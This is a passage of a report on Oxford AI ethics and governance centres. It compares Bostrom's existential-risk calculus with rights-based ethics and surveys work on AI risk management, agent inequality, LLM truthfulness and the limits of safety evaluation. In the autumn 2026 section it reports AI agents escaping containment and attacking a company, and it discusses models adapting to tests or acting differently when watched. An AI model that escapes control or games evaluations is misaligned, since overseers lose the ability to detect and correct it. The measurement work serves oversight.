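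The Council's resolutions are recommendations and do not bind states. The binding duties come from treaties the resolution cites, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and apply to the countries that have ratified them. In a June 2026 report, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights explained how those duties cover an AI system from its design onwards, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*.

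Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways. In *HRC63* (2026), a statement published by the International Service for Human Rights, civil society groups praised the resolution's attention to economic and social rights and to the environment, but regretted that it does too little about AI surveillance and its effects on freedom of assembly.

The rights Shany picks out from the text include privacy, non-discrimination, free expression, decent work and freedom from violence and harm. His summary of the threats doesn't mention the right to life or human extinction. Extinction is central for Bostrom, whose calculations give little weight to surveillance and bad labour practices unless they change humanity's long-term prospects.

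### Tiny probabilities and present claims

The usual complaint about Bostrom's calculation is that it lets tiny probabilities outweigh every claim that living people can make. On his figures, a research project with a one in a hundred million chance of preventing extinction is worth a hundred times as much as a vaccination campaign that will certainly save a million children. Yet nobody can tell a chance of 10⁻⁸ from one of 10⁻¹², or from zero. Bostrom himself illustrated the difficulty in a 2009 paper, *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon instead promises his victim an astronomical reward for handing over the wallet. If the reward is large enough, maximizing expected value seems to require the victim to pay.

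One reply is that Ord's estimate of one in six is not tiny, so a person who refuses to act on one-in-a-billion chances can still worry about it. This addresses the size of the danger but only partly addresses the remedy, because a catastrophe may be likely even if any one grant or law has too small an effect on it to measure. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Expert Comment*, argue that better tools are needed to measure even the safety of today's advanced AI.

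Another criticism accepts the use of expected value but disputes the calculation. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad argues that writers on the subject have inflated the value of reducing the risk. One mistake he identifies is overlooking the risks humanity would still face in later centuries. If every century carried Ord's risk of one in six, humanity could expect to last only about six more centuries after surviving this one. At Bostrom's billion lives per century, that makes about six billion future lives instead of 10¹⁶, and the same tiny reduction in this century's risk would be worth about 60 lives instead of a hundred million.

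Ord would answer that the risk won't stay so high. He thinks humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and can make itself lastingly safe if it gets through. A high risk now makes the work look urgent, but the work has astronomical value only if the risk later falls to almost nothing and stays there. On Bostrom's figure of a billion habitable years, that is a prediction about ten million centuries, and it's hard to see what evidence could support much confidence in it.

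Bostrom's critics also fear that such large stakes could justify anything, including violating the rights of people alive today. Ord is closer to Tasioulas here than one might expect, because he warns readers of *The Precipice* against thinking that an important cause permits dishonest means. But his warning doesn't follow from calculating the stakes, and someone guided only by that calculation would have no reason to respect rights.

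### Can future people have rights?

Rights-based ethics has its own difficulty with future people, because a right seems to need a holder and the people who will live in 2300 don't exist yet. Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher who shaped much of this debate, pointed out that large policies also affect which people are born, because they change who meets whom and when they have children. If a reckless policy leads to a poorer world in 2300, the people living then would never have existed without it, so it is hard to say how the policy wronged them.

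The first half of this objection has a good reply. If someone buries a bomb that goes off in two hundred years, the victims will have a right to life when it explodes, and the person who buried it will have violated that right, even though the victims weren't born when it was buried. Parfit's puzzle is harder, but many philosophers answer that a person can have a complaint about being denied basic protections even if they would otherwise never have been born.

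This reply covers everyone who will exist, but not people who never will. If humanity dies out, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ people never come into being, so there is nobody whose right to exist has gone unmet. Most defenders of rights accept this and don't think that merely possible people can demand to be created. Bostrom, however, counts those missing lives as the greater part of the loss. A better account of rights won't settle this disagreement, because it is about whether it is bad for happy people not to exist.

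### Can rights rank catastrophes?

Rights are useful for ruling out options, but less useful for deciding whether a government should spend its last billion pounds on pandemic defence or AI safety, since both protect the right to life. Bostrom's method gives an answer, provided someone can estimate the numbers it requires.

Defenders of rights can still rank some threats by comparing how serious the threatened interests are, how many people face the threat and how likely it is, without letting a huge number of trivial benefits outweigh one person's life. Tasioulas says that some decisions are better than others even where no single decision is best. A pluralist like him can say that a disaster killing a billion people is worse than one killing a thousand. He can't offer a complete ordering, and when the disasters are similarly bad he would leave the choice to a fair public process. A treasury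 official would find this unsatisfying, but the numbers in Bostrom's method are often guesses, and its rankings are only as reliable as those numbers.

The rankings diverge in Parfit's best-known example, which compares a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with a war that kills everyone. If only the victims' rights count, the second war is worse by about 80 million deaths, a small addition to the nearly eight billion in the first. Bostrom builds on Parfit's view that the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends human history.

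### Extinction and the right to life

If AI killed everyone, whether each death violated the legal right to life would depend on who caused it and who could have prevented it. States have a duty to protect people from foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies. The UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36 (2018), its official interpretation of the right to life, applied this duty to weapons of mass destruction and climate change, and mentioned future generations. Shany chaired the Committee at the time and helped draft the comment. A human rights lawyer can therefore object to an extinction risk from AI without a new theory.

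The argument may be stronger than Bostrom's in one respect. Suppose a company believes its product has a one per cent chance of killing everybody and builds it anyway. Large enough benefits could justify the gamble on an expected-value view, but on a rights-based view eight billion people can object that nobody asked them. In a related argument, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) say in *Expert Comment* that the public should expect more than promises of growth from companies that warn of existential risks.

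Extinction without violence is a harder case for the Institute's approach. If everyone freely decided not to have children, humanity would end, but no one would have violated anyone's right to life. Bostrom would still call it an existential catastrophe. As a pluralist, Tasioulas could also count it as a loss, for instance of human achievement, but he would have to appeal to one of his values other than rights.

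UN officials have begun to combine the two concerns. Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI and to set up independent verification of its safety when the Human Rights Council opened its session in September 2026, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). People worried about extinction have long asked for both measures.

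### Scholars on both sides

In their 2020 paper *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone had already argued against dividing research on AI and society into "near-term" and "long-term" camps. They say the labels conflate four separate questions: whether the work concerns present or future AI capabilities, whether the effects come soon or last for a long time, how certain the effects are, and how extreme they are. Surveillance technology, for example, exists today, but a government that used it to make itself impossible to remove could do harm for centuries. When the paper appeared, Prunkl was at FHI and Whittlestone was at Cambridge. Prunkl joined the Institute later that year.

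Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson made a more political case in *AI safety on whose terms?*, an editorial in *Science* in July 2023. They argued that technical fixes alone can't make AI safe, because its effects depend on the people and institutions around it, and that technologists shouldn't decide alone which risks count or whose values a system should follow. Their argument applies Tasioulas's idea of participation to safety research, and it doesn't require anyone to dismiss catastrophic risk. Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, had been a visiting fellow at the Institute earlier that year, according to *University of Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI*, a page from his research group, MINT. Tasioulas had thanked both Lazar and Prunkl for comments on his *Daedalus* essay. Nelson held a fellowship at the Institute in 2025.

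Russell has the longest record of moving between the two sides. In September 2013 he gave the keynote at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that FHI hosted in Oxford, as Sandberg records. By October 2026 he was a Senior Fellow of the Institute's Accelerator Fellowship Programme. The programme's list of fellows includes a topic for Shany and for Audrey Tang but none for Russell, so his fellowship doesn't yet show how much work on catastrophic risk the Institute will do. He was able to join even though he was Tasioulas's chief example of a mistaken ethics. Similarly, Cass Sunstein became one of the programme's first fellows while Tasioulas was still director, even though Tasioulas criticised Sunstein's work with Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony in his essay for treating bail decisions as mere predictions.

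Edward Harcourt, the present director, has written mostly about other things. According to the University of Oxford's summary of his view, thinking about machines is also an invitation to think about ourselves. His posts on the Institute for Ethics in AI blog deal with chatbots, "ethics-washing" and human invention. None of their titles mentions extinction or other speculative risks, though titles alone are weak evidence of his views on them. Tasioulas was clearer about his priorities. Oxford University's *Embedding philosophy in the ethics of AI* reports that he worried less about a distant future than about the immediate damage AI could do to individual dignity and democracy, though he did fear its use in war.

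## The Oxford Internet Institute and the AI Governance Initiative

Researchers at the OII and AIGI mostly study what governments, courts and companies should do about AI, and few spend much time on the foundations of ethics. Neither centre belongs to the Faculty of Philosophy. Their work still overlaps with that of the Institute, which has lawyers on its staff and a remit that includes governance.

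### What AIGI does

AIGI advises governments and trains people to work in them. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026), AIGI researchers help officials develop regulation, technical methods and international standards for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). The School also credits AIGI with informing debates at the UN and in the EU, UK and US, and notes that people affiliated with it hold senior roles at the EU AI Office and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). This is publicity, and the senior roles are weak evidence that AIGI shaped those bodies. It may have done so, or it may have recruited people who already had influence there.

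The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) focuses its international research on sharing AI's benefits, reducing its risks and preventing war, according to its *International AI Governance*. Agreements are hard to reach because rival states fear losing out and because their political and economic systems differ so much. A September 2023 proposal on AIGI's list would have an international body certify countries instead of companies. States could then refuse imports that rely on AI from an uncertified country, which would give governments a commercial reason to join. More recent work is about how states could check that others are keeping an agreement.

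Technical work has its own laboratory, the Technical Safety & Governance Lab in the Department of Engineering Science. Robert Trager, one of AIGI's directors, runs it with Fazl Barez, who works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Barez is also affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and used to be a research consultant at the AI company Anthropic, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Dr Fazl Barez*.

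Trager was a professor of political science at the University of California, Los Angeles, before he came to Oxford. His co-director is Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning. Older University pages list her under her earlier first name, Michael, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Maike Osborne* gives her current name and post.

AIGI's main funder is hard to identify, and may not be the Martin School, which hosts it. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is an obvious candidate because it has funded much of AI governance. This is only a guess, so AIGI's budget can't be reliably compared with FHI's.

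### Investors and risk management

Most research on AI governance is written for governments and AI companies, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) wrote *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) for investors. The paper draws on 60 interviews and six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries in Europe, North America and Asia. Most of the investors worked in stewardship teams, which try to influence companies as shareholders, for instance by meeting executives and voting at annual meetings. The roundtables covered what investors could realistically aim for and do, and what would help them do it.

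This design can show what interested investors think is possible, but not whether their pressure works. People who accept an invitation to discuss AI governance are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. The focus on shares in listed companies is a bigger limitation, because OpenAI and Anthropic were still privately owned when the roundtables took place. Most stewardship teams could therefore influence them only through listed companies that had invested in them, such as Microsoft and Amazon. Investors have more direct influence over chipmakers and cloud providers, which frontier developers depend on.

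AIGI's other large project of 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), is closer to its usual work. The paper has 29 authors, at least nine of whom appear on AIGI's list of people. In risk management, which industries such as aviation have used for decades, a company identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad it would be, decides how much risk is acceptable and puts controls in place. Every step is harder with frontier AI because developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, there is no long record of accidents, and there is no agreement on what level of risk is acceptable.

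These problems have legal consequences in Europe. Developers of general-purpose AI can follow an EU code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the AI Standards Hub, Marta Ziosi, the paper's first author, was a vice-chair of the code's working group on identifying risks. Her role is better evidence of AIGI's influence than the Martin School's general claims, because it ties a named researcher to specific rules.

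### Is AIGI only about catastrophe?

AIGI's work on "agentic inequality" shows that its interests are wider than catastrophe. An AI agent is a system that takes a goal and carries out the steps itself, such as filling in forms or negotiating a price. In a Perspective for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a team led by AIGI argues that unequal access to agents could widen the gap between rich and poor, or narrow it if good agents become cheap. The Oxford Martin School's *AI agents could give everyone a lawyer, an accountant and a negotiator* sets out three ways in which people's access may differ:

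- **Availability.** Some people can't use an agent at all, because of its cost, their language or digital skills, or where they live.
- **Quality.** Agents vary in how well they reason, how reliable they are and which other systems they can work with.
- **Quantity.** A company that can run a thousand agents is managing a workforce, whereas a person with one has only an assistant.

The team expects most people to get a basic agent, but the most valuable uses to remain unequally distributed. It cites an experiment in which a group led by Stanford researchers had buyer and seller agents haggle over real products. Buyers with the weaker agent paid about 2 per cent more, and sellers with the weaker agent lost up to 14 per cent of their profit.

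A 2 per cent disadvantage on a £20,000 car is £400, which is annoying rather than ruinous. But the same disadvantage could recur with rent, insurance and wages. Free basic agents wouldn't remove it, because the outcome of a price negotiation depends on how good an agent is compared with the other side's. They would help much more with tasks that have no opponent, such as applying for a benefit. So giving everyone an agent might greatly improve access to public services but do little to make markets fairer.

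The Institute could easily have published this work. It concerns fairness between people alive today, and Tasioulas's point about participation also applies, since someone who hands every negotiation to a machine may get a better deal but gives up some of the activity of negotiating. AIGI has also published on digital rights, on resisting authoritarian uses of AI and on how poorer countries can take part in developing the technology, but it focuses more on the most advanced systems and the largest risks. Its international papers since 2025 include a plan for several countries to develop advanced AI together, a survey of danger thresholds and a study of how Europe should prepare for artificial general intelligence.

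### What AIGI shares with FHI

FHI's strongest remaining connection with the University is probably through the staff of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The Initiative lists Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, as a Senior Researcher; Allan Dafoe, who set up FHI's governance team, as a visiting fellow; and Ben Garfinkel, who also worked at FHI, as a postdoctoral researcher.

AIGI also has close ties to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Dafoe's team became after it left Oxford. Trager is AIGI's co-director and GovAI's International Governance Lead, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Robert Trager*. Andrew Sutton is affiliated with both, and GovAI also lists Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the risk management paper, as an affiliate.

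The School was also FHI's first funder, but AIGI is a separate initiative that overlapped with FHI, and GovAI is FHI's more direct descendant. AIGI works mainly on rules that a government could adopt in the next few years. It has no equivalent of Bostrom's writing on simulated minds or the settlement of space.

### The automation study

An older study connects FHI, AIGI and the OII. In 2013 Osborne and the economist Carl Benedikt Frey estimated that 47 per cent of US jobs were at risk of automation, according to Exeter College's *Professor Maike Osborne*. They and a group of machine learning researchers first judged whether each of 70 occupations was automatable. An algorithm then learned which features went with each judgement, such as how much a job depended on persuasion, originality or manual dexterity, and estimated the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. The 47 per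 cent is the share of US workers in occupations with a probability of automation above 70 per cent.

Frey and Osborne's famous figure estimates the share of jobs that machines might become technically able to do over a decade or two. People often misread it as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear, but it does not account for whether employers would choose to automate them. Frey and Osborne also assessed each occupation as a whole. Economists who later assessed the separate tasks within each job arrived at much lower numbers, because most jobs include some tasks that are hard to automate.

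The project is connected to FHI through a workshop on machines and employment that helped to start it. The Martin School's programme on future technology, which Bostrom directed, co-hosted the workshop. Osborne joined the School in January 2015 as lead researcher of a new programme on technology and employment, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Professor Maike Osborne*. Frey is now an associate professor at the OII.

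Ten years after the study, the pair said that generative AI had widened the scope for automation but would also make many jobs easier for people with fewer skills, according to the Oxford Martin School. A count of threatened jobs can miss this second effect, because a worker may keep a job but earn less when more people can do it.

### Law and accountability at the OII

Sandra Wachter, Professor of Technology and Regulation, and Brent Mittelstadt, Professor of Data Ethics and Policy, are the OII researchers whose work is closest to the Institute's. They usually begin with a harm that an AI system causes, ask whether existing law covers it, and propose a new duty if it doesn't.

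Their 2024 paper with their OII colleague Chris Russell, *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, is a good example. It deals with what they call "careless speech", meaning answers that sound confident but contain mistakes, invented references or one-sided accounts. A single wrong answer may do little damage, but they worry that millions of them will gradually make science, education and public debate less reliable. The law deals less well with this kind of harm than with one large injury to an identifiable victim.

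The paper found that duties to tell the truth in European law mostly apply to particular professions, sectors or public bodies. A doctor who gives a patient false information may be liable, but a general chatbot that does the same may not be covered. The paper therefore proposed a legal duty on companies that provide language models to build systems that tell the truth, with open and democratic processes for deciding what this requires.

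An obvious objection to the proposal is that somebody has to decide what is true, and neither a company nor a government is a comfortable choice. The proposal is strongest where readers can check the answer, such as whether a cited court case exists. On contested questions in politics or history, a duty to show uncertainty and give sources would be safer than a duty to be right. The paper also shows how the OII's approach differs from that of Yuval Shany at the Institute, who starts with people's rights and works towards rules for AI. Wachter and Mittelstadt start instead with a gap in the rules.

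Wachter and Mittelstadt have long opposed waiting for AI to mature. In May 2023, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned about the dangers of language models and artificial general intelligence, they argued in *No need to wait for the future* (2023) that the danger was already here. That October, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the UK would not "rush to regulate" a technology it didn't yet understand. In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Mittelstadt called this view of what was known "overly bleak", since researchers had already done a great deal to explain how AI works and to map its worst social and ethical risks.

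### Two comments from autumn 2026

By September 2026, talk of losing control of AI had spread well beyond specialists. TheWrap reported that in July, agents running on OpenAI's models had broken out of their containment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several safety and ethics staff had also left the leading AI companies. Researchers from AIGI and the OII published comments on the University's website within a month of each other.

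In *Flying blind into the AI age*, published on 21 September 2026, Osborne and Barez argue that present instruments can't show whether AI is slipping out of human control. They want better instruments, which they see as a realistic way to restrain both the technology and the companies that own it.

Osborne explains the problem more fully in *Maike Osborne*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a US charity. She regards AI as a real existential threat and thinks researchers' ability to measure AI systems is falling behind their ability to build them. Officials rely on single scores from fixed tests, without knowing how uncertain a score is or when it stops being valid. She proposes using Bayesian inference, which starts from a range of possible values and narrows it as evidence comes in.

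For example, a model that passes all of 100 safety tests has a measured failure rate of zero. But if every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent seemed equally likely beforehand, those passes justify 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about 2.9 per cent. If people used the model a million times a day, it could fail almost 29,000 times a day despite its perfect score. Even this estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way whether or not it is being watched.

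Osborne questions that last assumption, asking whether test results can reveal how a system will behave in use "even in principle". She also wants every safety claim to state its assumptions and when it expires, because companies keep updating their models. Many companies have promised to add safeguards if a model reaches some dangerous ability, and she points out that these promises depend on how well monitoring can detect that ability.

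Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a professor at the OII, takes a more sceptical view in a paper with Gasser and Marco. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) argues that models adapt to the tests they face, so stricter protocols and better benchmarks can reduce the problem but never remove it. The three still see a use for measurement, but they want oversight bodies that can notice when their own tests are becoming unreliable and change them. Their position partly overlaps with Osborne's, since a safety claim with an expiry date also has to be re-examined. He and they differ more over whether to start by improving the tests or the institutions that use them.

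Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue in *AI's existential crisis*, published on 20 October, that if companies say their technology could threaten humanity's existence, the public, which funds and fuels it, should demand more than promises of economic growth. Frey made the same point more bluntly in an interview with Info-Tech Research Group, saying roughly that the industry tells people its product will take their jobs at best and kill them at worst, then asks not to be regulated.

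One can accept this argument without believing the warnings. The companies owe an explanation either for imposing an enormous risk on people who never agreed to it, if the warnings are sincere, or for misleading the public about what they sell, if the warnings are exaggerated. The comment therefore doesn't mean that Mittelstadt and Wachter have abandoned their 2023 position that the important dangers are present ones.

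In their comments, both pairs want people outside the companies to have more power over them, rather than letting the companies judge themselves. Osborne and Barez think what's missing is evidence, while Mittelstadt and Wachter think it's a fair return for the public. Each pair needs what the other asks for, because a regulator can't enforce a safety duty without a way to detect breaches, and precise measurements change little if no one has to act on them.

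### Ties to the Institute

The Institute has much stronger formal ties to the OII than to AIGI. Ekaterina Hertog holds a joint post at the Institute and the OII, and the two share the Schwarzman Centre. AIGI has no known joint post or paper with the Institute. AIGI's list of people does not include Edward Harcourt or Caroline Green, who lead the Institute and its research. Trager's other Oxford post is at the Blavatnik School of Government. AIGI's closest tie to the OII is Ziosi, who studied algorithmic bias and AI policy there as a doctoral student, according to RegHorizon's *Marta Ziosi*.

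The centres share research topics much more often than they share staff. AIGI published a paper on digital rights in February 2025, and Shany works on the same subject at the Institute. AIGI has also studied how international scientific assessments of AI risk should work, and Carina Prunkl, a senior research fellow at the Institute, is a lead writer of one such assessment. Neither overlap shows that the two centres worked together.

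Teaching may eventually bring the three centres closer. In October 2026 the University announced a master's degree on governing AI. The announcement, *New Oxford MSc tackles the challenges of governing AI* (2026), presents accountability, public benefit and legal responsibility as some of the hardest questions AI raises. All three centres have staff who could teach these subjects, but it is not yet clear which centres will take part. The degree would formally link the Institute to the OII or AIGI if its philosophers taught alongside their researchers.
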